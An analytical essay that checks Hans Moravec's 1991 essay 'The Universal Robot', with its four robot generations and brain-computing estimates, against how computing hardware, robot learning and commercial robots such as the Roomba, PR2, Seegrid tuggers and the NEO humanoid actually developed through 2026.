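# Hans Moravec's "The Universal Robot" (1991): its forecast of four robot generations, checked against what happened

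## What does the essay claim, and how does it arrive at its dates?

Hans Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) is a 4,700-word forecast of how robots would develop over the next half-century. Moravec earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1980 with a camera-equipped robot that a large remote computer steered through obstacle courses. That year he began directing the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University.

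The best robots of 1991 cost as much as houses and had only a few profitable uses, such as spot-welding and spray-painting cars. Moravec expected this to change once manufacturers could mass-produce a "universal robot", a machine that does many physical jobs by running different programs, just as a personal computer does many jobs with data. He forecast four generations of these robots, one per decade, and compared each to a stage in the evolution of animal minds.

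| Generation | Dates | Comparison | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dumb robot | c. 2000–2010 | Reptile | Moves around, finds objects and handles them under fixed programs |
| Learning | 2010–2020 | Small mammal | Adjusts its choices in response to "pain" and "pleasure" signals |
| Imagery | 2020–2030 | Monkey | Rehearses tasks in a world model, software that predicts what its actions would do |
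| Reasoning | 2030–2040 | Human | Combines the world model with a reasoning program |

From about 2050, on this schedule, machines could replace people "in every essential task". Moravec called them mind children, meaning humanity's cultural descendants.

### Publication history

Moravec dated the essay July 1991, and it appeared that September in the catalogue of Ars Electronica, a festival in Linz, Austria. His own publication list, *Hans P. Moravec*, records nine printings between 1991 and 1999, including one in the magazine *Analog* in January 1992.

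NASA reprinted the essay in *Vision-21* (1993), the proceedings of a symposium held in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was also an invited speaker, and his "The Coming Technological Singularity" is in the same volume. An earlier Vision-21 symposium, in April 1990, is easy to confuse with this one, but its subject was space travel. *Industrializing the Near-Earth Asteroids* (Sercel 1990) gives a fair idea of the earlier programme.

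The 1993 NASA text is almost word for word the same as the 1991 version. In the abstract, humanity has "transcended" rather than "shaken off" some of its inherited limitations, but the dates and figures are the same, so the 1993 printing is not an updated forecast.

The essay also became a chapter in the book *The World of 2044*. Moravec's list dates the chapter 1994, and a library catalogue gives the same year for the book. Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute wrongly dates the chapter August 1998, which would make it a forecast from just before the first generation's decade.

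### Why Moravec bet on robotics

Moravec described two older routes to machine intelligence. Cybernetics researchers used simple circuits to imitate small nervous systems. They built machines that learned to recognise simple patterns, and turtle-like robots that found their way to a lighted recharging hutch. Artificial intelligence researchers tried to reproduce rational thought in large computers, and by 1965 their programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers.

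In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to those computers. Moravec calls the result a shock. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot programs needed hours to find and lift a few blocks on a tabletop. Many attempts failed outright, and a six-month-old child did much better. The gap remained in 1991. Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's hundred best chess players, but a person had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

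Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Every human and most animals can do these things, so nobody finds them impressive. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The parts of the brain that do it are poorly organised for the job, and people seemed good at it only because they had no competition.

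Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic. William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, and everything after the 527th was wrong. A computer passed a billion digits in 1989. Moravec judged computers and people about equal at narrow kinds of reasoning, such as chess, and computers a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

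The observation is now called Moravec's paradox, although Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar points in the 1980s. Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), argues that nobody has tested it empirically, that it reflects what AI researchers find worth working on, and that it cannot predict which problems will turn out easy or hard for AI. This seems a fair complaint about the paradox as a general law, because researchers chose tasks such as chess, calculus and block-stacking, and a few chosen tasks are weak evidence for a rule about all tasks. But the essay's argument depends only on the narrower claim that robots of 1991 were far worse at perceiving and moving than programs were at reasoning, and there Moravec was reporting his own field's experience.

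Moravec concluded that neither of the older routes, copying the brain and conventional AI, would be the quickest. Copying a brain is slow because examining a working one in detail is very tedious. Conventional AI had imitated some rational thought, but he judged that to be "only about one millionth of the problem". Its programs also had no common sense, so a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. He thought robotics was repeating the evolution of animal minds by adding a few abilities at a time, and that researchers could consult real nervous systems for hints.

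Moravec puts reasoning last in the table, although it is supposedly the easy part. Reasoning programs need small amounts of clean information, and camera data is voluminous and noisy. Only the third generation's world model would give these programs information clean enough to reason about.

### From a retina to a brain

To put dates on all this, Moravec needed to know how much computing a brain does. He started with the retina, which is a well-understood piece of nervous tissue and does a job that robot vision programs also do, namely picking out edges and motion in an image. The essay gives just the result. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, sets out the steps:

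- About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling changes in light over one patch of the image. One complete image therefore involves a million edge or motion detections.
- The retina processes about ten such images per second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions per detection.

Multiplying these gives 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ operations per second. In 1991 that was the power of a Cray 2, a world-leading supercomputer. Moravec then multiplied by 10,000 to scale from the retina to the whole brain, which gives 10¹³ (ten trillion) operations per second.

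This is an estimate of the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's function, and it would not be enough to simulate every cell. In the 1998 chapter, Moravec uses a higher total, 10¹⁴ instructions per second, but even that allows each of the brain's 100 billion neurons only 1,000 instructions per second. He grants that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate what a thousand neurons do together.

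The retina figure is fairly concrete, but the multiplication by 10,000 is much less well supported. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he scaled up by the number of neurons. The 1998 chapter gives the retina about 100 million neurons and the brain 1,000 times as many, which would yield 10¹². By volume, the same chapter makes the brain 100,000 times larger, which would yield 10¹⁴. The factor in the 1991 essay lies between the two. Scaling by either measure assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per neuron, or per cubic centimetre, as the retina does, and the calculation includes no separate evidence for that.

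### Two growth rates

The forecast starts from the speed of ordinary computers in 1991, which Moravec gives only indirectly. He says the first universal robot needs a billion operations per second, about a thousand times what desktop computers and robots then had. That implies they ran at about a million operations per second, or one MIPS (million instructions per second).

The essay then contains two different rates of improvement. In the body, Moravec writes that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, and that work already under way in laboratories could sustain this for several decades. This amounts to a doubling every two years. In the abstract, he assumes a thousandfold increase "in the next decade", or a doubling every year. If a thousandfold improvement takes T years, an ordinary computer reaches P operations per second in the year

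1991 + T × log₁₀(P / 10⁶) / 3

| Operations per second | Thousandfold in 20 years | Thousandfold in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ (retina; first universal robot) | 2011 | 2001 |
| 10¹² (low estimate for a brain) | 2031 | 2011 |
| 10¹³ (the essay's estimate for a brain) | 2038 | 2014 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec's later estimate for a brain) | 2044 | 2018 |

The first generation's date requires the abstract's faster rate, since at the slower rate its computer would arrive in 2011, just after its decade ends. The fourth generation's date fits the slower rate, which gives 2038. That falls within 2030–2040 and agrees with Moravec's remark that hardware should match the brain in "less than fifty years". His passage on reasoning also uses the slower rate, since it describes computers becoming a million times faster in forty years. At the faster rate, computers would match the brain by 2014, so computing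 power would not explain a wait until the 2030s. Fast growth until 2001 followed by slow growth would not quite explain it either, since computers would then match the brain in about 2028.

Moravec pictured the first robot's computer as perhaps ten processors, each performing 100 million operations per second, which narrows the gap. A processor of that speed requires only a hundredfold improvement, achievable by about 2004 even at the slower rate. He does not make this argument himself, though, and ten processors cost more than one.

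Moravec gives no computing figures for the middle generations. The learning robot has "more powerful computers" and the world model requires "another big increase". He seems to have dated these generations by spacing them evenly between the first and last.

### How the brain estimate changed, and how it compares with real computers

The 1991 figure was the second of three that Moravec used. The first, which he wrote up in 1974, was about 10¹². He reached it by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. AI researchers, who had been working with one-MIPS machines for twenty years, considered it horribly pessimistic. Moravec thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers within about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

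Nobody funded such a project. By the mid-1980s he had used the retina to arrive at an estimate of 10¹³. From the historical fall in computing costs, he predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach that figure by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he based the estimate on volume instead of neuron count, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and it rose to 10¹⁴. He now expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach the new figure by about 2030. This required a hundred times as much computing per dollar as before, but the date hardly changed because costs had begun to fall faster.

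In forecasts of this type, even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the date relatively little. A tenfold error moves it by less than seven years at the slower growth rate and by little more than three at the faster rate.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives a later and largely separate estimate. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing in FLOP/s, which are arithmetic operations per second on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Estimates based on modelling the brain's mechanisms, the approach he trusted most, ran from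 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The essay's figure is at the bottom of that range.

Carlsmith put less weight on Moravec's method of scaling up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, in this case the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He added that some recent neural-network models of retinal neurons imply higher estimates, though he considered this weak evidence. The 1991 number is therefore still defensible as a low guess, but the argument for it is less so.

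The hardware arrived early. Moravec reports that by 2004 Seegrid, which he and Scott Friedman had started in 2003, was building self-navigating vehicles with about a billion operations per second on board. That is within the first generation's decade, although he now compared this much power to a guppy instead of a reptile. In 2020 Carlsmith listed Nvidia's V100 processor at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for roughly $10,000. Going from 10⁶ to 10¹⁴ in 29 years means a thousandfold improvement about every eleven years, which is close to the abstract's rate and nearly twice as fast as the rate that fits the fourth generation's date.

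The comparison is rough because Moravec was counting instructions on general-purpose computers, while the V100's figure is a peak for simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Many programs run far below that peak. The V100 is also a data-centre part, not designed for use inside a robot. Its memory is thousands of times smaller than the 100 terabytes that the 1998 chapter estimates for the brain, at one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. Still, the comparison would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude for the hardware to have arrived late.

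### The missing software

Long before the essay, John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, had raised the obvious objection that a fast computer does nothing without the right program. He held that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

The two men argued the point in 1976. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that computers were a million times too weak and compared AI to early aviation. He wrote that flight is heartbreakingly difficult with a weak engine, but "with enough power anything will fly". He argued that known brute-force methods would solve most AI problems on fast enough machines, and that faster machines would also let researchers find better methods by experiment.

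McCarthy, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), replied that current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He called the claim about brute-force methods "simply false", and argued that a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one but takes longer. McCarthy calculated from Moravec's own estimates that fully processing one large image should take 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if a brute-force solution to vision existed, somebody should have been able to demonstrate it.

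This is a strong argument against the idea that the programs already existed. It is weaker against the idea that speed helps people discover them, since a researcher who waits two days for each image will not try many variations. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase. Ten years later, when he reviewed the manuscript of Moravec's book *Mind Children*, he found the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate".

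In the 1991 essay, Moravec raises the software question directly and answers it with a research plan, in which robotics develops from the bottom up, as described above, while conventional AI perfects its reasoning programs. He does not estimate how long the software would take to write, though his schedule works only if it is ready when the computers are. He admits that good world models will need "a large community of patient researchers", but he adds no years for their work. Carlsmith cites a later exchange in which Moravec calls computer power the pacing factor for AI, and the essay's dates make sense only on that view.

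Machine learning has since changed the form of the objection. Developers now produce much of their software by training, which itself takes a lot of computing. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but needed about 10¹⁹ to learn how. By 1998 Moravec had anticipated part of this. He expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside robots, to do the training and copy the results into every robot. But in 1991 he had listed neural nets among the fads of the previous decade, and his dates accounted only for the computer inside the robot.

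## Did the first two generations arrive by 2020?

By 2010 computers were fast enough for Moravec's first generation, and companies had sold millions of single-purpose robots, but nobody was mass-producing one that did many jobs. During the 2010s laboratories got robots to learn from success and failure, as Moravec had forecast for the second generation, though companies still weren't selling a universal robot that such learning could improve.

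### What the first robot had to do

Moravec wanted a robot that could travel efficiently over flat ground and safely over rough terrain and stairs, find objects nearby, and handle most of them. Some jobs would need special tools or sensors. His examples include cooking gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, cleaning bathrooms, tuning up a particular make of car, weeding a lawn, fetching goods in a warehouse and investigating bomb threats. He expected factories to buy the robots first and households to follow when the price fell.

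He also sketched a design in which each wheel sat on its own telescoping leg, so that the robot could climb stairs by lifting one wheel at a time, as a five-wheeled Hitachi base had done in the 1980s. The robot would have two or more arms with dexterous hands. It would use a few small transmitters around the workplace to determine its position, a wide-angle sensor to monitor its surroundings, and a precise 3D camera to locate objects to grasp.

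Moravec dropped legs from his design before the first generation's decade began. The robot in *A conceptual universal robot* (Moravec, 1998) rolls only on flat floors and depends on lifts, ramps or special carrier carts for stairs and rough ground.

### The computing power arrived on time

High-end desktop computers had just reached 1,000 MIPS, the essay's billion operations per second, when Moravec published *Rise of the Robots* in *Scientific American* in December 1999. By 2008, a $1,099 laptop could run at about 10,000 MIPS, according to the magazine's revision of the article that year.

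Some robots had far more computing power than Moravec's essay specified. Boss, a self-driving Chevrolet Tahoe from Carnegie Mellon and several companies, had ten processors, the number Moravec had pictured for the first universal robot. Each processor had two cores and, according to *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009), ran at 2.16 gigahertz. Even at one instruction per clock cycle per core, the ten together could perform about 43 billion operations per second, 43 times the essay's figure.

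### Robots for one job at a time

Boss also shows how well robots could navigate by 2007. It competed that year in the Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. In DARPA's first contest for driverless vehicles, in 2004, the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles of a 142-mile desert course. Three years later, eleven finalists had to drive 52 miles around a former air base, alongside one another and fifty cars with human drivers. Six finished, three of them with some human help.

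Boss won by about 19 minutes, although software errors twice caused it to make needless U-turns. The course had no pedestrians, traffic lights or bumper-to-bumper traffic, and Urmson and colleagues thought no one yet knew how to validate such a complex system for public roads. Still, it was a strong result for navigation, one of the abilities the first generation needed.

The commercial success was the Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner that the American company iRobot launched in 2002 and sold for about $200. iRobot's annual report for 2010, *Form 10-K* (2011), puts its sales of home robots over eight years at about 6 million. Moravec had expected home vacuum cleaners to come after industrial robots, once industry had paid for the development of a good sense of space. The Roomba reached homes without that sense of space. It moved more or less at random, sensed only obstacles right next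 to it, and could get trapped in clutter. The essay gives the first generation "the personality of a washing machine", which roughly fits the Roomba, and like a washing machine it did only one job.

iRobot's military robots did two more things on the essay's list. The PackBot and its relatives climbed stairs, using flippers instead of telescoping wheels, and helped soldiers deal with bombs. The company had sold more than 3,500 of them, at prices from about $20,000 to $195,000. But they were mainly a way for a soldier to be present at a distance. They could avoid obstacles and follow a series of waypoints, and a person decided most of the rest.

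Kiva Systems, founded in 2002, supplied warehouse robots to customers including Staples and Gap before Amazon agreed in March 2012 to buy it for about $775 million. Kiva built a good business without robots that could handle varied objects. Its machines carried whole shelving units to human workers, who picked out the items. CNNMoney's *Amazon buys army of robots* (2012) wrongly describes the machines as picking up items from shelves.

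### One robot for many jobs

The closest thing to a universal robot in 2010 was the PR2, made by Willow Garage, a Californian robotics company. It had wheels, two arms, sensors and 16 processor cores, and it came with free software for navigation, perception and handling objects. Its grippers were much simpler than Moravec's dexterous hands, and it could not climb stairs. It could locate itself with its own sensors, so it did not need his transmitters.

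In the spring of 2010, a Berkeley team programmed a PR2 to fold towels it had never seen before. Ness (2010) reports that no autonomous robot had done this reliably before. Cloth is hard for robots to handle because it changes shape whenever they touch it. The PR2 folded fifty towels in a row, and the team measured an average of nearly 25 minutes per towel. This was an advance on the block-stacking robots of the 1970s, but a customer would not have paid for it.

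Willow Garage then gave eleven PR2s to laboratories, which proposed to teach them to clear tables, empty dishwashers, put away groceries and fetch things around a building. These tasks are very close to the essay's list of jobs, but in 2010 they were research proposals. In IEEE Spectrum's *Willow Garage Giving Away 11 PR2 Robots Worth Over $4 Million*, Eric Berger of Willow Garage compared robots to computers, as Moravec had, because computers also went from solving specific problems to general use. He thought many of the biggest remaining problems were in software and applications.

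The PR2 never came near mass production. About 24 were in use in August 2011, when Willow Garage released a one-armed version for $285,000, according to *Willow Garage slashes price (and arm) of PR2 robot for research* (2011). By May 2013 there were about 40, according to a company spokesman quoted in Slashdot's *Willow Garage Makes Open Source Robots for Researchers*. The two-armed model, which like the best robots of 1991 cost as much as a house, was then listed at $400,000.

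iRobot did sell a cheap programmable robot, the Create, which was based on the Roomba and had 32 sensors and an open cargo bay. It was aimed at people who wanted to experiment, and anyone who wanted it to pick things up had to add a gripper. So there were programmable robots with arms and mass-produced robots without them, but not the combination that the essay's forecast depends on.

### How the timetable moved

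Moravec kept revising the schedule, and the changes are informative:

| Published | First generation | Second generation | Fourth generation (human level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | c. 2000–2010, with 1,000 MIPS | 2010–2020 | 2030–2040 |
| December 1999 | By 2010, with 5,000 MIPS | No date; 100,000 MIPS | By 2040 |
| October 2003 | Perhaps by 2020, with 10,000 MIPS | Within about 30 years; 300,000 MIPS | Possibly within 50 years |
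| 2008 revision of the 1999 article | By 2010, with 20,000 MIPS | No date; 100,000 MIPS | By 2040 |

The 1999 dates only just agree with the essay, putting the lizard-like first generation in the last year of its decade and human-level robots in the last year of theirs. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) postponed the first generation to about 2020, the second to about 2033 and the fourth to about 2053, although a caption in the same article still puts human-scale robot intelligence before 2050. An undated slide of Moravec's, headed *2030*, also places the learning robots about a decade later than the essay does.

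The 2008 revision again dated the first generation to 2010, which was then two years away. Most likely, somebody updated the computer speeds but not the forecast, so the 2003 dates are probably a better guide to what Moravec had come to believe.

Moravec's computing requirement rose twentyfold between 1991 and 2008. If computing power doubles every year, meeting the higher requirement takes little more than four extra years, and a few high-end desktops already ran at 50,000 MIPS in 2008. So by Moravec's numbers, a shortage of computing power cannot explain why no universal robot existed in 2010.

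Moravec gave a better explanation in the 1999 article, where he described small companies whose robots worked technically but failed commercially. Customers had to call in experts to install a robot or change its route, which cost too much for a job like floor cleaning. They also rejected robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Moravec reckoned that a robot had to work for six months before its first serious mistake. In the 1991 essay he called for reliability but set no such standard. The six-month standard would be hard to meet in cooking or car repair, where far more can go wrong.

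In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec added that commercial mobile robots tended to use techniques that had first worked in a laboratory about ten years earlier. By that rule, the Berkeley towel-folding method would have reached customers around 2020 at the earliest.

The methods were also slow to develop. *To See the World* (Moravec, 2004) gives the history for navigation. Moravec's Stanford robot of 1980, whose program took from 1974 to 1979 to develop, lost its way about every 20 metres. Sonar maps, which he developed from 1983 to 1990, increased that distance to about 1,000 metres. Detailed 3D maps took from 1992 to 2002. Each step required both faster computers and five to ten years of work, and navigation was only one of the abilities on the list.

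### What Moravec's company built

Moravec tried to turn those 3D maps into products through Seegrid. He designed the business in response to the failures he had described, so that customers could teach a robot its route themselves, without wires or markers. The first product was supposed to be a light cart, ready in about a year. By late 2007 the company had sold its first dozen robots, "tuggers" that pull loads around factories and warehouses.

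A person walks a tugger along its route once. Four wide-angle stereo cameras take about one view per second, and the software picks out a few thousand distinctive patches in each view and estimates their positions. It merges these into a chain of 3D maps covering a 30-metre "tunnel" around the route. When the tugger later drives the route alone, it compares its camera views with the stored maps. Each estimate of the tugger's position uses thousands of uncertain patches, so the system still works when the lighting changes or objects have moved.

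This worked well enough to sell, though not in large numbers. Levin (2015), in *Robots Already Are Driving Vehicles for a Supermarket*, reports sales of about 300 machines at $100,000 each, but Seegrid's own history, *Trusted Autonomy for the Real World*, reports that the company sold only its hundredth that year. Seegrid had gone bankrupt in 2014 and reorganised in January 2015 with new money from Giant Eagle, a supermarket chain that was both its majority owner and a customer. Seegrid's vehicles had driven a million miles for customers by 2018 and 15 million by 2023.

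Moravec had also planned vacuum cleaners and security robots, but neither appears in Seegrid's history. Its first autonomous lift truck came in 2022. Seegrid solved the installation problem, and its mileage suggests that it made progress on reliability. But even though Moravec was an expert in robot navigation and was working on the part of the problem he knew best, the company took about fifteen years from its founding to reach a million miles of hauling loads along taught routes.

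### How the second generation was meant to learn

A first-generation program is a fixed list of steps: do A, then B, then C. A second-generation program has alternatives at each step, such as A1, A2 or A3, each with a numerical weight for how desirable it is. "Pain" programs detect trouble, such as collisions, and lower the weights of the alternatives the robot has just used. "Pleasure" programs raise those weights when things go well, such as when the robot finishes a job efficiently or its batteries are well charged.

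The essay's example is a robot making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. It can chop with its right hand (A1) or its left (A2), but when it uses the right, its elbow hits something. A first-generation robot would keep hitting it until the owner moved the robot or the manufacturer fixed the program. Moravec gives no numbers, so the ones below are only an illustration. They assume the robot picks each hand with a probability proportional to its weight, a collision halves the weight of the hand in use, and a job without a collision adds 2 to it.

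| Event | Weight, right hand | Weight, left hand | Chance of using the right hand next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Right hand, collision | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Right hand, collision | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Left hand, clean job | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Right hand, collision | 1 | 6 | 14% |

After three collisions, the robot mostly uses its left hand, even though nobody has rewritten the program. An owner could also train it deliberately if the pleasure program responded to the word "good" and the pain program to "bad". Moravec thought a robot with enough alternatives could slowly learn new tasks this way.

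This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Both methods have to determine which of several recent actions deserves the credit or blame. Moravec proposes adjusting all of them, so a collision also counts against the way the robot was holding the meat. Over many jobs this should even out, because a harmless choice will occur in good jobs as well as bad ones.

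Reinforcement learning usually learns what to do in each situation, whereas Moravec's scheme attaches one weight to each alternative. If his robot moved to the other side of the counter, where its left elbow hits the cabinet instead, it would have to unlearn its habit. Reinforcement learning can also accept a penalty now for a larger reward later, while Moravec's scheme has no explicit way of looking ahead. His scheme also requires the programmer to supply every alternative, so the robot can learn to prefer its left hand but cannot invent a new way of chopping.

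### Learning robots in the 2010s

Experiments in the 2010s went beyond this in some ways. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning and Large-Scale Data Collection*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) had between 6 and 14 robot arms pick objects out of bins for two months. The arms made about 800,000 attempts, and the system automatically checked whether each grasp had worked. A neural network trained on these results learned to predict from a camera image whether a given movement would end in a successful grasp. Robots using the network failed on roughly a fifth of their attempts with new objects, while a hand-designed program failed on a third or more.

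This method clearly improved on the essay's because nobody had to list the possible grasps in advance. But one arm working alone at the same pace would have needed 1 to 2.5 years to learn a single skill, whereas Moravec imagined a robot adapting to its owner's kitchen after a few knocks.

Training by praise and criticism also worked on a small scale. In a method called TAMER, a person watches a program act and gives it positive or negative signals. The program learns to predict those signals and chooses the action with the most positive prediction. This is close to Moravec's "good" and "bad", except that TAMER takes the situation into account. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) used it to teach a wheeled robot five simple behaviours, such as going up to an object or keeping a certain distance from it. These are much easier than cooking, and the robot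 relied on an external motion-capture system to locate things.

Researchers were also working on learning by imitation earlier than Moravec expected. He placed it in the third generation in his 1999 and 2003 articles, but by 2010 the University of Southern California had taught a PR2 robot basic movements, such as pouring a cup, as part of its work on imitation.

Robots on sale in 2020 could learn much less from their owners. A Seegrid vehicle could learn a route. The more expensive Roombas could map a home, and after a software update that August, iRobot's app could suggest no-go areas where the robot kept getting stuck. This is a very modest version of the Stroganoff example, with the owner approving the change. Sony's aibo, a robot pet dog that did no housework, came closest to conditioned learning, since it adjusted its behaviour in response to praise and petting.

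## How do the robots and AI of 2026 compare with the third and fourth generations?

By late 2026, more than halfway through the decade Moravec forecast for the third generation, robots were learning in simulation much as he had described. But nobody was selling a robot that could cook a meal by itself, and probably only thousands of humanoid robots were doing useful work. An AI program without a body, however, had helped solve a mathematical problem that had gone unsolved for more than a century.

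### How the third generation was meant to rehearse

Moravec expected second-generation robots to be very tedious to teach, whether their owners wrote new programs or used reward and punishment. The third generation's world model lets a robot practise in its head. In the Stroganoff example, it would work like this:

1. The robot simulates the kitchen and its own body.
2. It runs through the recipe many times in the simulation.
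3. Whenever its simulated elbow hits the simulated cabinet, the software lowers the weights of its recent choices, just as it would after a real collision.
4. The robot then cooks for real, with weights that already favour the other hand.
5. Afterwards it replays what it did and tries variations, so that it does better next time.

The second-generation robot in the earlier illustration had to collide three times before it used its left hand most of the time. A third-generation robot would have all three collisions in its simulation.

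Moravec also thought a robot might invent some of its own programs. This requires a simpler program that scores how close a series of actions came to the desired result. During repeated simulations, the scores serve as the "good" and "bad" signals that train the robot. The idea is attractive because it is often easier to judge a result, such as whether a plate is clean, than to produce it.

The hard part is making the simulation accurate. A robot entering an unfamiliar kitchen sees only surfaces, so it has to know what the counters probably contain and how much force turns a tap. Moravec added that it would need knowledge that evolution took millions of years to give us, such as when a height is dangerous, how hard to throw a stone and whether an animal is a threat. If the simulation gets such things wrong, the robot will practise actions that may not work in the real kitchen.

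Moravec expected researchers to build this knowledge in. The essay mentions Cyc, a ten-year attempt in Austin, Texas, to write down common sense. Its staff estimated they would need more than 100 million logic sentences about everyday objects and actions.

### Training in simulation

An early success came in 2019, before the third generation's decade began. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI trained neural networks entirely in simulation to control a human-like robot hand, using roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

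No simulator could reproduce a real hand and cube exactly, so OpenAI kept changing the simulated cube's size, the friction and other physical properties. The network had to learn to cope with all these variations, and the real hand was, in effect, one more. The hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and in 20% when it took 26, the hardest case. Sensors inside the cube measured how its faces were turned, and a conventional algorithm chose which turns to make.

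Moravec's robot would rehearse in a simulation of its owner's kitchen. OpenAI's network also rehearsed in simulation, but it prepared in advance for a huge range of possible cubes. This approach needs no accurate model of any particular place, but it needs far more practice.

Training in simulation has worked very well for walking. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026) in November, Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, said that most modern humanoid robots walk using controllers that learned in simulation, whereas older ones relied on hand-designed control. He also credited better hardware. The international RoboCup competition drew 55 humanoid football teams in 2026 and staged a demonstration match with eleven robots on each side. Walking probably suits simulated training particularly well, because the simulator has to represent little more than the robot's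 body and the ground.

### Robots that learn how the world behaves

Kitchens contain many more kinds of object, and here researchers have increasingly let neural networks learn the physics from recordings. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model that Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could predict the effects of a robot arm's movements.

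The software uses these predictions to plan the arm's actions. It looks for the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal, which the researchers supplied as a photograph. In two laboratories that were new to the model, arms picked up an object and put it in the right place in 65% of attempts with boxes and 80% with cups. Planning took about 16 seconds per action.

This is a real but slow version of the third generation's central idea, and it didn't require anyone to write down 100 million sentences. The robot is still far from being able to make dinner. If each move succeeds 80% of the time, failures are independent and the robot gets no second tries, the chance of making ten successful moves in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Moravec's later standard was six months of work before the first serious mistake.

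Vision-language-action models usually leave out the explicit rehearsal. They turn camera images and a verbal instruction directly into movements, which they have learned mainly by imitating recordings of people operating robots. The American company Physical Intelligence, in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), added practice on real robots. People corrected some of the robots' mistakes, and a second network estimated how close each robot was to finishing its job. Actions that made more progress than expected counted as good.

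That second network does almost exactly what Moravec wanted his scoring program to do, although the robots practised on real objects instead of simulated ones. They folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest jobs, the extra training more than doubled the amount of work the robots completed in a given time and roughly halved their failures. However, the company had to specialise its general model for each job with more practice on that job, whereas Moravec expected customers to get a new skill by loading a program.

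### What was on sale in late 2026

The essay's example involves chopping beef, and chopping remains difficult for robots. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* lists vegetables and tangled cables among the simple things that AI-powered robots struggle with, and beef is probably no easier than vegetables.

The closest thing to Moravec's household robot is NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, far less than the $400,000 PR2. Its hands also come much closer to what Moravec wanted, with artificial tendons, a sense of touch and control over how hard they grip. But Vargas (2026) points out in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

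Human operators make up for the missing autonomy. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that 1X's NEO would reach American homes in late 2026 and that operators would steer it at first. By October, the robot was on sale and controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) in the Russian magazine Компьютерра. Hale (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*, says it is already shipping to homes but gives no firm evidence of how many have arrived.

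A robot doing a chore under a person's remote control is evidence of good hardware, but little evidence that the robot could do the chore alone. Makers' videos often don't make clear whether a person is in control. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten of these videos on 28 October. Three, all from the company Figure, were labelled as autonomous, one was partly labelled, five gave no indication, and one had no captions to check. A missing label doesn't prove that a person was controlling the robot, but it makes the video weak evidence of autonomy.

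Alex Zhou, the founder of LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports his estimate that only a few thousand were actually working, and that most of the others were bought for entertainment. These are one businessman's guesses, but he has no obvious reason to play down the market. For comparison, the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, mostly machines that do a fixed job in a factory.

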